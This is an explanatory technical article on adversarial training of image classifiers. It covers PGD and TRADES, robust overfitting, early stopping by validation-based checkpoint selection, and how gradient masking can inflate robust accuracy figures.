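# Early-stopped PGD adversarial training as a baseline for robustness claims

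## Background: adversarial training and how its success is measured

Adversarial training teaches neural networks, chiefly image classifiers, to resist inputs deliberately altered to cause mistakes. The network trains on altered images instead of ordinary ones, and an attack algorithm generates new alterations against the current network throughout training. The standard version, from 2017, uses an attack called projected gradient descent (PGD). Many variants followed, most with higher reported scores. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, then reported that the 2017 method matched virtually all of these gains if one kept an earlier saved copy of the network instead of the last one. Keeping the copy that scores best on held-out data is called early stopping, and the early-stopped baseline is plain PGD training with early stopping.

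### Adversarial examples and threat models

An adversarial example is an input changed slightly, within a stated limit, so that a classifier gets it wrong. In a well-known demonstration from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) shifted the values in a photograph by about the smallest amount that an 8-bit image can record. This changed the photograph's classification by GoogLeNet, a large image classifier.

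Their explanation is that small changes add up. Take a unit that multiplies each of n inputs by a weight and sums the results, and let m be the average size of a weight. If every input moves by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the sum moves by ε·m·n, which can be large when n is large, however small ε is. The same reasoning leads to the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), an attack that takes little computation. The attacker computes the gradient of the loss (a number that measures how wrong the network's prediction is) with respect to the input. The gradient's sign shows whether raising or lowering each pixel value increases the loss, and the attacker moves every value by ε in the direction that increases it, in a single step.

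A threat model defines what counts as a "slight" change to an input by specifying which changes the attacker may make. A defence can't be tested without this definition. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) also includes the attacker's goals and knowledge in the threat model. These hardly vary in the work discussed here, where any wrong answer counts as a success for the attacker, who knows the network completely.

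Two limits are common. Under the L-infinity norm, no pixel value may change by more than ε, usually 8/255, where 255 is the full range of a value. Under the L2 norm, the limit applies to the Euclidean length of the whole change, often 128/255. A 32-by-32 colour image has 3,072 values, so an attacker who spreads the L2 change evenly can move each value by only about 2.3/255, but may instead concentrate the change on a few pixels. Carlini and colleagues concede that neither limit describes real attackers well. They defend such limits as exact enough to test, and argue that a network that fails under them will almost certainly fail under more realistic threats too.

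The main test bed is CIFAR-10, which *The CIFAR-10 dataset* (Krizhevsky, Nair and Hinton) describes as 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. It is small enough for repeated experiments and hard enough that different methods get different scores. On MNIST, an older set of handwritten digits, the leading methods of 2019 all scored near 96% under attack, so there was little left to compare.

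### The min-max objective and the PGD attack

Ordinary training adjusts the network's weights, θ, to make the average loss on the training images small. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put an attacker inside that average:

min over θ of E [ max over δ ∈ S of L(f(x + δ; θ), y) ]

Here x is an image, y is its correct label, f is the network, L is the loss, δ is a change to the image, S is the set of allowed changes, and E is the average over images. The inner maximum is the highest loss an attacker can cause with an allowed change. The outer minimum is over the network's weights, which training adjusts to make that loss small. If the loss were close to zero for every allowed change, no attack within the threat model could succeed.

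Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so PGD approximates it. The attack starts from a random allowed change and repeats one update:

δ ← clip(δ + α · sign(g), −ε, +ε)

where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the altered image and α the step size. The clipping is the "projection" in the name. It returns any value that has strayed outside the allowed range to the nearest point inside it.

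If a pixel's red value is 100 on the scale of 0 to 255, an attack with a limit of 8/255 can move it anywhere between 92 and 108. In this example, the step size is 2/255 and the random start puts the value at 105. The gradient is positive at the first step, so the value rises to 107, still inside the limit. If the gradient is positive again at the second step, the value would rise to 109, but clipping cuts it back to 108. If the second gradient is negative, the value returns to 105. The attack updates all 3,072 values in the image at once, each according to the sign of its own gradient, and a further clip keeps them between 0 and 255. For an L2 limit, the projection instead shrinks the whole change to the image whenever its length exceeds the limit.

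PGD-10 takes ten such steps. Mądry and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 network with seven steps of 2/255, enough to move a value most of the way across its allowed range.

To test how far an approximate attack can be trusted, Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The end points were far apart, but their losses were nearly equal, with no extreme outliers. From this they conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better than PGD, though they granted that isolated, far more damaging changes might exist where gradients do not lead. Training on the one-step FGSM attack, by contrast, left the network with no resistance to PGD when the allowed changes were large, because the network adapted to the narrow family of changes that FGSM produces.

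After PGD alters a batch of images, the trainer updates the weights on them as in ordinary training. This takes more computing time because every update first needs a full attack on the batch. Adversarial training is typically more than ten times slower than ordinary training, according to *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2019).

### Epochs, checkpoints and the learning rate

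An epoch is one pass through all the training images. In *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020) trained for 200 epochs in batches of 128 images, or about 78,000 weight updates. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at one point during training, and a run can save as many checkpoints as disk space allows.

The learning rate sets how far each update moves the weights. Under a stepwise schedule, it stays constant for a long stretch and then drops abruptly. Gowal and colleagues started at 0.1 and divided the rate by ten halfway through training and again at three quarters. Rice and colleagues likewise cut it at epochs 100 and 150. The large early steps make fast progress, and the small later ones let the weights settle. In the 2017 experiments, the loss on attacked training images fell sharply at each cut.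 But accuracy on attacked test images can fall while accuracy on attacked training images keeps rising, which Rice and colleagues named robust overfitting.

### Clean accuracy and robust accuracy

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the network classifies correctly. Carlini and colleagues ask every author to report it, because a defence that ruins performance on ordinary images is often useless. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the network still classifies correctly under a named attack. Many papers report robust error, which is 100% minus robust accuracy.

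Robust accuracy is reported under a named attack because the true value, the share of images for which no allowed change causes a mistake, is usually infeasible to compute. Any attack will miss some harmful changes, so a measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true one, and a better attack can only lower that bound. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues had a clean accuracy of 87.3%, and its robust accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven-step PGD and 45.8% under twenty-step PGD. Results vary more widely on the code page that Zhang, Yu and colleagues maintain, where a single released network scores from 81.58% down to 52.92%, depending on who attacked it and how. Robust accuracies are comparable only if they were measured under comparable attacks.

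Worse, a defence can disable an attack without removing the adversarial examples. In gradient masking, the gradients near an image no longer show which changes would fool the network, so PGD fails to find them and the network looks robust. Carlini and colleagues suggest checking for this by comparing attacks that use gradients with attacks that don't. The gradient-free attacks should do worse, and if they do better, masking is the likely reason. They also warn against testing only with the attack used in training, since the network may have adapted to that attack.

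Measured robustness depends on the choice of images as well as the choice of attack. The training set is used to fit the weights, and a separate validation set is used to make decisions such as which settings to use or which checkpoint to keep. The test set should be used only once, to measure the final result. If someone compares many checkpoints on the test set and reports the best, its score will partly reflect luck on those particular images. CIFAR-10 has no official validation set, so researchers must set aside some of the 50,000 training images themselves, and not everyone did. Goodfellow and colleagues had used validation images this way before PGD training was introduced, deciding when to stop adversarial training of a digit classifier by its error on attacked validation images.

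### The TRADES loss

Most of the later argument concerns the TRADES method of Zhang and colleagues, a rival to plain PGD training. The method starts from the fact that robust error, the share of images a network gets wrong under attack, is the sum of natural error and boundary error. Natural error is the share of images the network gets wrong without any attack. Boundary error is the share it gets right when clean but wrong after some allowed change pushes them across the decision boundary, where the network's answer switches.

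A classifier with higher clean accuracy can have lower robust accuracy. In one toy example, the inputs are points between 0 and 1, and the correct label flips every ε. A classifier that follows the labels exactly has 100% clean accuracy but zero robust accuracy, because every point lies within ε of a flip. A classifier that always answers "positive" scores 50% on both.

TRADES accordingly gives each part its own term:

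L(f(x), y) + β · max over δ ∈ S of KL(f(x + δ), f(x))

The first term is the ordinary loss on the clean image, which rewards correct predictions. In the second term, KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of predicted probabilities is from another and is zero when they agree. The inner attack searches for the allowed change to the image that moves the prediction furthest from the clean one, and the loss penalises that movement. This term does not use the true label. Plain PGD training has only one term, the loss on the attacked image against its true label.

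The weight β (1/λ in the paper) controls how much TRADES favors robustness over clean accuracy. On a ResNet-18, a mid-sized network, Zhang and colleagues measured 91.31% clean accuracy and 26.53% robust accuracy at β = 0.1, 87.01% and 44.68% at β = 1, and 81.72% and 50.64% at β = 5. A comparison between TRADES and plain PGD training, which has no such weight, therefore depends on the choice of β. Their main results use β = 1 and β = 6.

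### The claims as they stood in early 2020

*cifar10 challenge* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) provided the reference point for plain PGD training, a network that the method's inventors had offered for public attack. It released the network's weights in December 2017 and listed its robust accuracy under 20-step PGD as 47.04%. Zhang and colleagues compared this with TRADES at β = 6, reporting 56.61% on the same type of network under a 20-step attack with practically the same perturbation limit (0.031 rather than 8/255, or 0.0314). Both networks had public leaderboards, which showed the following results by the end of 2019.

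| Attack | PGD training (released network) | TRADES, β = 6 | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 55.55% | 61.06% | 5.5 |
| 20-step PGD | 47.04% | 56.61% | 9.6 |
| Strongest attack listed | 44.71% | 53.07% | 8.4 |

The strongest attack differed between the two networks, so the last gap is only approximate, but TRADES leads whichever rows are compared. With the larger β, its clean accuracy was 84.92%, lower than the 87.30% that Zhang and colleagues give for the older method. With β = 1, its clean accuracy was higher than the older method's, at 88.64%, but its robust accuracy was 49.14%, only about two points ahead, so most of the gain in robustness came with the larger β.

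There were still good reasons to take the gain seriously. PGD training was one of the few defences that had survived serious attack. In the comparison by Zhang and colleagues, five other defences, which all relied on masked gradients, kept between 0% and 15% accuracy under attack. TRADES had also won the robust-model track of the NeurIPS 2018 Adversarial Vision Challenge, a public contest with about 2,000 submissions, on a different data set and against other entrants' attacks. Rice and colleagues wrote that the field typically viewed TRADES's CIFAR-10 score as "a substantial algorithmic improvement" over plain PGD training.

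The 47.04% came from a network that another team had trained more than a year earlier, using its own code, attack settings during training and choice of when to stop, so the new loss may not account for the whole gap.

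## How robust accuracy peaks and then falls during training

In ordinary image classification, test accuracy tends to rise slowly until the end of training, so the best checkpoint is usually the last one or close to it. In PGD adversarial training, however, Rice and colleagues found that robust accuracy on test images peaks partway through a run and then falls, usually by several percentage points.

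### A 200-epoch run on CIFAR-10

The main example repeats the CIFAR-10 experiment of Mądry and colleagues. The network is a Wide ResNet, an image classifier with extra channels in each layer. This one has 28 layers and is ten times the standard width. It trained for 200 epochs in batches of 128 images, with a weight decay of 0.0005, which pulls the weights slightly towards zero at every update. Training and testing both used the PGD-10 attack with steps of 2/255 and a perturbation limit of 8/255. The learning rate started at 0.1 and fell tenfold at epoch 100 and again at epoch 150.

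Training looks normal for the first 100 epochs. Soon after the first learning-rate cut, robust accuracy on the 10,000 test images jumps to 56.8%, the highest value of the run. Nearly half of the training computation comes after this peak. Most of the decline happens soon after the peak, and robust accuracy averages 48.6% over the last five epochs.

Robust accuracy peaks at a similar point in a smaller network. In *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, Wei, Guo and Wang (2025) trained a pre-activation ResNet-18 for 200 epochs, and its robust accuracy peaked at epoch 108.

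The decline in robust test accuracy is not visible in the two metrics a researcher would naturally watch. Robust accuracy on the training images keeps rising throughout, and clean accuracy on the test images rises slightly, from 86.1% at the best checkpoint to 86.6% at the end. In the split that Zhang and colleagues used to motivate TRADES, natural error falls by half a point, while boundary error, the share of images that the network classifies correctly but an attacker can cause it to misclassify, grows from 29.3% to 38.0%.

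A larger network does not prevent the fall in robust accuracy. Rice and colleagues varied the width of the Wide ResNet, and at every width the best checkpoint had lower robust accuracy on the training images than the final one. At twice the original width, the largest their hardware could run, robust test accuracy peaked at 58.2% and then fell seven points to 51.2% by the end of training. Both figures are higher than at the original width.

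### Other data sets and attack limits

The same experiment on three more data sets gave the same pattern. SVHN contains photos of house numbers, CIFAR-100 has small images like CIFAR-10's, but in 100 classes, and ImageNet has about 1.3 million training photos in 1,000 classes. In the table, "best" is the highest robust accuracy of any checkpoint on the test images, and "final" is the average over the last five epochs. The clean accuracies come from the same checkpoints.

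| Data set | Attack limit | Best robust accuracy | Final robust accuracy | Fall in points | Clean accuracy, best checkpoint | Clean accuracy, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | L-infinity, 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% | 6.6 | 89.8% | 90.0% |
| SVHN | L2, 128/255 | 74.8% | 73.6% | 1.2 | 92.8% | 93.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | L-infinity, 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% | 8.2 | 86.1% | 86.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | L2, 128/255 | 71.6% | 68.9% | 2.7 | 88.7% | 89.0% |
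| CIFAR-100 | L-infinity, 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% | 6.7 | 52.7% | 54.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | L2, 128/255 | 43.2% | 37.5% | 5.7 | 62.5% | 60.1% |
| ImageNet | L-infinity, 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% | 22.8 | 63.0% | 49.5% |
| ImageNet | L2 | 37.0% | 5.2% | 31.8 | 59.9% | 36.8% |

On the three sets of small images, the fall is larger under the L-infinity limit than under the L2 limit. It is proportionally largest on CIFAR-100, where the network loses almost a quarter of its robust accuracy under the L-infinity attack. Wei and colleagues compared L-infinity limits of 2, 4, 6 and 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and found that the fall was fairly mild at 2/255 and grew more severe as the limit rose.

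Some gap between "best" and "final" would appear even if robust accuracy fluctuated around a constant level, because "best" is a maximum and "final" is an average. This effect can't explain much of the gap on the small images, where robust accuracy fell by up to 8.2 points but varied over the last five epochs with a standard deviation of less than half a point. Only the 1.2-point fall for SVHN under L2 is close to the size of that variation.

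The ImageNet figures require more caution because Rice and colleagues started from two models that another team had already trained and released. The L-infinity model began at 33.6% robust accuracy, climbed to 37.3% at one checkpoint and then deteriorated, with a standard deviation of almost nine points over the last five epochs. How long it had trained before its release is unknown. The L2 model had already trained for at least 110 epochs, and it changed little until the learning rate dropped to 0.001. Clean accuracy also collapsed in both runs, unlike on CIFAR-10. The two runs are good evidence that continued training can ruin a robust ImageNet model, but they give little indication of how far robust accuracy would fall in a run of normal length.

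*When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared optimisers, the rules that turn gradients into weight updates. In one 100-epoch ImageNet run, the training attacks alternated between an L-infinity limit and an L1 limit (a cap on the sum of all changes to the image). With stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the optimiser Rice and colleagues used, robust accuracy under the L-infinity attack fell from 22.2% at the best checkpoint to 8.4% at the last, and clean accuracy fell from 56.0% to 51.0%. The evaluation used only 2,000 images and the training attack was unusual, so the exact size of the fall may not carry over to plain PGD training.

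Their CIFAR-10 runs look much more like the original curve. On a pre-activation ResNet-18 trained with SGD, robust accuracy fell from 45.8% at the best checkpoint to 41.7% at the last, while clean accuracy rose from 78.6% to 82.4%. Yan and colleagues chose the best checkpoint on a small validation subset, so the gap does not come from selecting the highest test score. On a large vision transformer, a type of network that hardly anyone trained adversarially in 2020, robust accuracy fell from 34.3% to 25.6%. With Muon, a newer optimiser, it barely changed on two of the three convolutional networks but dropped by about nine or ten points on the transformers. Robust overfitting is therefore very common, but it does not occur with every combination of network and optimiser.

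### Does the learning-rate schedule cause the fall?

Because the peak on CIFAR-10 comes straight after the first cut in the learning rate, the abruptness of the cut is an obvious suspect. Rice and colleagues tested this on a pre-activation ResNet-18, which reaches a peak robust accuracy of 53.3% under the usual stepwise schedule. They tried four smoother alternatives:

- Many small cuts: the rate starts at 0.1 and drops by 0.01 every 50 epochs, over 500 epochs.
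- Linear decay: the rate stays at 0.1 for 100 epochs, slides to 0.01 over the next 50 and remains there for the last 50.
- Cosine decay: the rate follows a cosine curve from 0.1 down to zero over 200 epochs.
- Cyclic: the rate climbs in a straight line from zero to 0.2 during the first two fifths of the run, then descends in a straight line to zero.

Replacing the stepwise schedule's sudden learning rate cut with a smoother schedule made the curves smoother, but in every case robust overfitting still appeared and peak robust accuracy was lower. Most of the smoother schedules peaked well before the end of training. The cyclic schedule had its best checkpoint near the end, but extending it to 300 epochs lowered both its best and final robust accuracy.

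On SVHN, the learning rate started at 0.01 rather than 0.1, and robust accuracy began to fall before any cut in the learning rate. Under the L2 limit, it began to fall after the ninth epoch. Rice and colleagues infer that overfitting starts once the learning rate is below some threshold, and that training on SVHN was below it from the beginning.

Tuning the stepwise schedule raised peak robust accuracy only slightly. Moving the first learning rate cut to an earlier epoch, between 60 and 90, gave peaks of 52.6% to 53.1%, slightly worse than cutting at epoch 100. Raising the starting learning rate to 0.5 reduced the peak to 49.0%. The only change that helped was a deeper cut, to 0.006 instead of 0.01, which raised the peak to 54.0%, a gain of little more than half a point. That gain could be luck, because each setting has only one reported score, which is the best of many checkpoints on the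 test images. Robust accuracy still fell after the peak under all of these settings.

A sufficiently short schedule can end training before robust accuracy starts to fall. Rice and colleagues trained a network with the one-step FGSM attack for 50 epochs under a cyclic schedule, and it finished at 46.8% robust accuracy. A 200-epoch stepwise run with FGSM peaked at 46.3% and ended at 40.2%. Choosing the length of the schedule is therefore another way of choosing when to stop, because the network learns too little if the schedule is too short and still overfits if it is too long.

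Researchers have proposed several causes of robust overfitting. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) argue in *Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance* that cutting the learning rate makes the network better at memorising, which upsets its balance with the attacker. In *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, Lee and Chung (2026) blame training images that the network cannot learn robustly and fits by memorising noise. Wei and colleagues point to the network's declining use of features that several classes share.

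### Why the last checkpoint understated plain PGD training

Because robust accuracy peaks and then falls, a method's score depends heavily on when it is measured. On the Wide ResNet, the same training run yields 56.8% at its best checkpoint and 48.6% at its last. If a researcher compared the best checkpoint of a new loss that had no effect with the last checkpoint of plain PGD training, the new loss would appear to gain 8.2 points. That is most of the lead that TRADES held over the released PGD network.

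The released network's robust accuracy of 47.04% is close to the replication's final 48.6% and far below the replication's peak, even allowing for the longer attack. This suggests that the released weights came from late in training, after robust accuracy had started to fall. The TRADES figure came from a checkpoint soon after the first learning-rate cut, so much of the apparent gap could reflect the stage of training rather than the loss function.

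Using the last checkpoint for both methods would make the comparison more even, but it would still mix up how robust a network each method can produce with how quickly robustness decays if training continues. A method that only slowed the decay would have higher robust accuracy at epoch 200 without ever having produced a more robust network than plain PGD training did at its peak. The peak matters more to someone who wants to deploy a network and can save any checkpoint.

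### Catastrophic overfitting in single-step training

Robust overfitting is easy to confuse with a more severe failure that affects training with one-step attacks such as FGSM. In *Fast is better than free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) used FGSM training to reach 45% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 in about six minutes, but many other attempts had failed. They traced the failures to what they called catastrophic overfitting, in which robust accuracy under a PGD attack drops to 0% within a couple of epochs, even on the training images, while the network still resists FGSM.

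The likely reason is that FGSM produces a narrow range of changes. From an unaltered image, it moves practically every pixel value by the full limit. When Wong and colleagues ran PGD against collapsed networks, the successful changes did tend to lie further inside the limit than those that succeed against a healthy network. Starting FGSM from a random allowed change, with a step of 10/255, avoided the collapse in their short runs and gave 46.1% robust accuracy under a 50-step PGD attack.

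A PGD test on training data is enough to detect the collapse. Wong and colleagues ran five-step PGD on a single batch of training images and stopped training when robust accuracy suddenly dropped. With this check, FGSM training from unaltered images kept 38.9% robust accuracy instead of ending at zero.

*Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, 2026) reports an FGSM training run on CIFAR-10 in which robust accuracy under PGD-10 on validation images fell from 45% to 0.5% in a single epoch. Checkpoints saved every 25 batches showed that most of the drop happened within about 75 batches, while clean accuracy rose. The attack used to measure robust accuracy must also be strong enough to detect the collapse. Under a three-step PGD attack, measured robust accuracy rose to 86% during the collapse, a clear case of gradient masking.

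Catastrophic overfitting and the decline in robust test accuracy can occur separately. When Rice and colleagues trained with FGSM under the long stepwise schedule, the recommended step size of 10/255 eventually led to catastrophic overfitting. Reducing it to 7/255 prevented this, but robust test accuracy still fell by 6.1 points from its peak. In PGD training, the network trains against the same attack that exposes the decline on test images, and it becomes increasingly resistant to that attack on the training images. A PGD check on a training batch would therefore miss the decline at every epoch, and detecting it requires images held out of training.

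## How a checkpoint is chosen on validation data

Choosing a checkpoint by its test score slightly inflates that score, so Rice and colleagues urge researchers to use a separate validation set. They also tested whether a small one is good enough.

### The selection procedure

On CIFAR-10, the procedure has four steps:

1. Set aside 1,000 of the 50,000 training images and train on the other 49,000.
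2. After each epoch, attack the 1,000 validation images with PGD and record the robust accuracy.
3. Whenever this robust accuracy reaches a new high, save the network's weights in place of the previous saved copy.
4. After training, load the saved weights and measure their clean and robust accuracy on the 10,000 test images, once.

The attack in step 2 can be the same PGD-10 attack as in training. It has to run again after every epoch, because perturbations that caused errors one epoch ago may no longer do so.

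Early stopping can run the whole training schedule and keep the checkpoint with the best validation accuracy. Halting once validation accuracy has failed to improve for, say, 20 epochs would save computing time, but this is risky under a stepwise learning-rate schedule. Robust accuracy jumps after the first cut in the learning rate, so such a rule might halt training at epoch 80 and miss the jump at epoch 100. Running the whole schedule avoids this but requires training for many epochs whose weights nobody will use.

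The validation attacks add only about 2% to the computation. Each PGD step takes one forward and one backward pass through the network, as does the weight update, so PGD-10 training takes about 11 forward-backward passes per image in each epoch. Attacking a validation image takes ten, plus a forward pass to get the prediction. The computation per image is nearly the same, but there are 49 training images for every validation image.

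### The ResNet-18 experiment and the headline figures

Rice and colleagues report one run of this procedure, on a pre-activation ResNet-18. The checkpoint with the best validation score had a robust accuracy of 53.1% on the test images, while the highest test score of any checkpoint in the run was 53.3%. The difference is 20 of the 10,000 test images, and both checkpoints had a clean accuracy of 81.8%. The validation curve followed the test curve closely throughout training.

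Rice and colleagues chose the checkpoints for their headline results on the test set instead of on validation data. For the Wide ResNet, they took the checkpoint with the highest robust test accuracy, 56.8%. They acknowledge that this leaks information from the test set. They report no validation experiment for the Wide ResNet, so the size of the resulting bias has to be estimated from how noisy the scores are.

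### Noise and bias in the scores

A validation score is an average over a sample of images. Its standard error is the typical distance between that score and the one that an unlimited supply of similar images would give:

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

The standard error of a robust accuracy p, written as a fraction and measured on n images, is √(p(1 − p)/n). With p = 0.53 and n = 1,000, this is √(0.53 × 0.47/1,000) ≈ 0.016, or about 1.6 percentage points. On the 10,000 test images, it is about 0.5 points. Halving the standard error takes four times as many images, and images used for validation can't be used for training.

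Neighbouring checkpoints often differ by less than a point, but they can be compared more precisely than the 1.6-point error suggests because all are scored on the same 1,000 images. If the sample contains many hard images, all the scores drop together and the ranking hardly changes. When two checkpoints are compared, only images that exactly one of them gets right affect the difference between their scores. If d is the share of such images and the two checkpoints have similar accuracy, the standard error of the difference is about √(d/n).

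If two checkpoints from nearby epochs disagree on 10% of the images, the standard error of their difference in accuracy is 1.0 point. It would be 2.2 points if each checkpoint were evaluated on a separate sample of 1,000 images.

The late decline is easy to detect at this level of noise. Even if a checkpoint from the peak and one from the end of training disagreed on 20% of the images, the standard error of their difference would be 1.4 points, and the Wide ResNet's fall of 8.2 points is almost six times as large. Choosing among the few checkpoints closest to the peak is closer to guesswork, but a wrong guess makes little difference because those checkpoints are almost equally robust. This is probably why the ResNet-18 lost only 0.2 points when its checkpoint was chosen on only 1,000 images.

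However, the chosen checkpoint's validation score is biased upwards. If ten checkpoints are equally robust and their scores differ only by chance, the one with the highest error in its favour is chosen. The highest of ten independent, normally distributed errors is on average about 1.5 standard deviations above zero. In the example with 10% disagreement, the part of the error that the checkpoints don't share has a standard deviation of about 0.7 points (1.0 divided by √2), so the chosen checkpoint's score would overstate its robustness by about 1.1 points. Step 4 removes this bias by measuring the chosen weights on test images that weren't used to choose them.

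When a researcher chooses a checkpoint on the test set, the bias stays in the published figure, but it is smaller because the test set has 10,000 images instead of 1,000. The errors shrink by a factor of about three, and the best of the ten checkpoints would look about 0.3 points too good. The Wide ResNet's scores give a similar estimate. Its robust accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.41 points over the last five epochs, and the highest of five such scores would on average be about half a point above their mean. Part of that variation reflects real changes in the network, so the bias is probably less than half a point.

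An unbiased figure for the Wide ResNet would therefore probably be a few tenths of a point below 56.8%. This difference hardly affects the finding that robust accuracy falls by about eight points. But it could decide which of two methods ranks higher when they are half a point apart, so both methods then need the same selection rule, which largely cancels the bias.

Checkpoint selection can also matter when there is no overfitting. When Rice and colleagues added 500,000 images with machine-made labels to the training data, robust accuracy on the test images varied by almost ten percentage points across epochs, even after training had converged. Sampling error on 10,000 images is too small to explain this variation, so the checkpoints must have differed in real robustness, and a validation set can be used to choose a good one.

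### Other ways to choose

Gowal and colleagues chose checkpoints more carefully in their 2020 study of adversarial training. During training, they attacked 1,024 validation images with PGD-40 and kept the weights with the highest robust accuracy. They also trained two networks for each setting, kept the one with the better validation score, and only then ran a much stronger attack on the full test set. Running the PGD-40 check after every epoch would add about 8% to the compute needed for PGD-10 training, while training a second network doubles the compute.

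With the longer attack, a checkpoint is less likely to look robust merely because ten steps were too few to break it. Training a second network probably helps less. When Gowal and colleagues trained the same Wide ResNet ten times, robust accuracy under the final attack averaged 50.80%, with a spread of 0.23 points. Even a perfect choice between two such runs would gain little more than a tenth of a point on average, and a validation set of 1,024 images is much too noisy to make that choice well. Training twice does protect against a run that has gone badly wrong.

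It is also better to measure the peak than to assume where it lies, because it can shift between similar runs. Their Wide ResNet reached its highest validation accuracy about 75 minutes into a 90-minute run, while the peak in the very similar run by Rice and colleagues came just after the halfway point. A fixed stopping point, such as epoch 76 in the public TRADES code, needs no validation images, but it may be wrong if the settings change.

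With a cyclic learning rate, a researcher can instead tune the length of the run so that the last epoch is also the best, as in the 50-epoch FGSM run by Rice and colleagues. Once someone has found the right length, later runs are short and need no checks after each epoch.

Finding that length can take a lot of compute, though, because each candidate length needs its own run. Trying 30, 50 and 80 epochs takes 160 epochs of training and gives three networks to compare, whereas one 200-epoch run gives 200 checkpoints. The comparison also has to use validation images. Choosing the length by test accuracy would bring back the same upward bias, and readers would find it harder to notice because the paper would report only a "final" checkpoint.

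### When the selection attack is too weak

For selection, PGD-10 only has to rank the checkpoints correctly, even if it doesn't measure their true robust accuracy. Rice and colleagues acknowledge that stronger attacks exist but consider PGD-10 good enough for studying overfitting. The ranking can be wrong, however, if some checkpoints have masked gradients, because PGD then overestimates their robustness.

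Li, Liang and colleagues (2024) found such a case in *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*. They trained ResNet-18 networks with TRADES on CIFAR-100, changing only the random seed between runs. After each epoch they ran PGD-10 on validation images, and they kept the checkpoint with the highest robust accuracy. They then tested it with AutoAttack, a fixed ensemble of four attacks that has become the standard test of robust accuracy. Its attacks include APGD, a version of PGD that adapts its step size, and Square Attack, which searches at random without using gradients. The table compares the chosen checkpoints from two seeds.

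| Measure | Regular seed | Unstable seed |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 53.6% | 55.9% |
| Robust accuracy, PGD-10 | 24.4% | 28.7% |
| Robust accuracy, APGD | 23.9% | 19.2% |
| Robust accuracy, Square Attack | 24.3% | 12.2% |
| Robust accuracy, AutoAttack | 20.3% | 10.4% |

Selecting by PGD-10 accuracy would favor the unstable network, which leads by 4.3 points, even though its robust accuracy under AutoAttack is only about half the other network's. Square Attack lowers its accuracy far more than PGD-10 does, which suggests gradient masking. APGD still overestimates the unstable network's robustness but ranks the two correctly, so a better gradient attack would have been enough to avoid the wrong choice here.

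Li and colleagues called a run unstable if its robust accuracy was at least eight points higher under PGD-10 than under Square Attack. With the settings used for the table (β = 3, batches of 256 images and a constant learning rate of 0.1), seven of ten seeds were unstable. All ten were unstable at β = 1 and none at β = 6. Smaller batches and higher learning rates made instability more common. Cutting the learning rate during training did not prevent it at β = 1, where all three runs were unstable and averaged 28.8% robust accuracy under PGD-10 but only 4.8% under AutoAttack.

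The problem was much rarer on CIFAR-10, where one of 18 runs was unstable, at β = 1. These results give little reason to doubt TRADES's best-known CIFAR-10 scores, which are for β = 6, but they show that a selection rule can work for one loss function, data set and group of settings and fail for another.

The suspected cause is the second term of the TRADES loss, which penalizes predictions that change under attack. A network can keep this penalty low without becoming robust if gradient steps barely change its predictions. In some epochs of an unstable run, accuracy was higher on the attacked training images than on the clean ones. Plain PGD training has no such term, so this explanation does not directly apply to it. Gowal and colleagues also found moderate gradient masking in networks trained with MART, another rival method.

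To catch masked checkpoints, Li and colleagues added a second test to the selection rule. It uses a quantity called the first-order stationary condition (FOSC), which they compute at the end of each validation attack:

FOSC = ε · ‖g‖₁ − ⟨δ, g⟩

Here δ is the change the attack found, g is the gradient of the loss at the altered image, ‖g‖₁ is the sum of the gradient's absolute values, and ⟨δ, g⟩ is the sum of the products of δ and g over all pixel values. FOSC estimates how much further the loss could rise within the allowed limit.

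When a pixel value has a positive gradient and a perturbation limit of 8/255, it contributes nothing to FOSC if the attack has raised it by the full 8/255. If the attack has instead lowered it by 8/255, it contributes 16/255 times its gradient, because the attack ended at the wrong end of the allowed range. A large total means that PGD has failed to converge, so the robust accuracy measured with it is unreliable. In one unstable run, FOSC rose sharply at epoch 102 while robust accuracy under PGD-10 barely changed.

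The amended rule requires a checkpoint to reach a new high in PGD-10 accuracy and have an FOSC below a set threshold. Whenever FOSC exceeded the threshold, Li and colleagues added random noise to the first ten batches of the next epoch to push the network out of the masked state. The seeds that had been unstable then averaged 24.5% under PGD-10 and 20.0% under AutoAttack, almost the same as the regular seeds. The FOSC test adds very little computation because it can run alongside the validation attack.

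### Stopping the attack instead of the training

"Early-stopped PGD" also has an unrelated meaning. In *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2020) use it for an attack that stops early while producing training images. Before each step, their algorithm checks whether the network already misclassifies the altered image. Once the network does, the attack takes τ more steps and stops. If τ equals the maximum number of steps, this is ordinary PGD.

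Stopping PGD early is meant to avoid training on needlessly extreme images. Full-strength PGD can push an image far across the decision boundary into another class's region, and a network that has to fit such images may lose clean accuracy. Stopping sooner gives the network easier images at first and harder ones later, as it learns to withstand more steps, and also saves computing time. This method does not determine which checkpoint to keep, and a researcher can combine it with ordinary early stopping.

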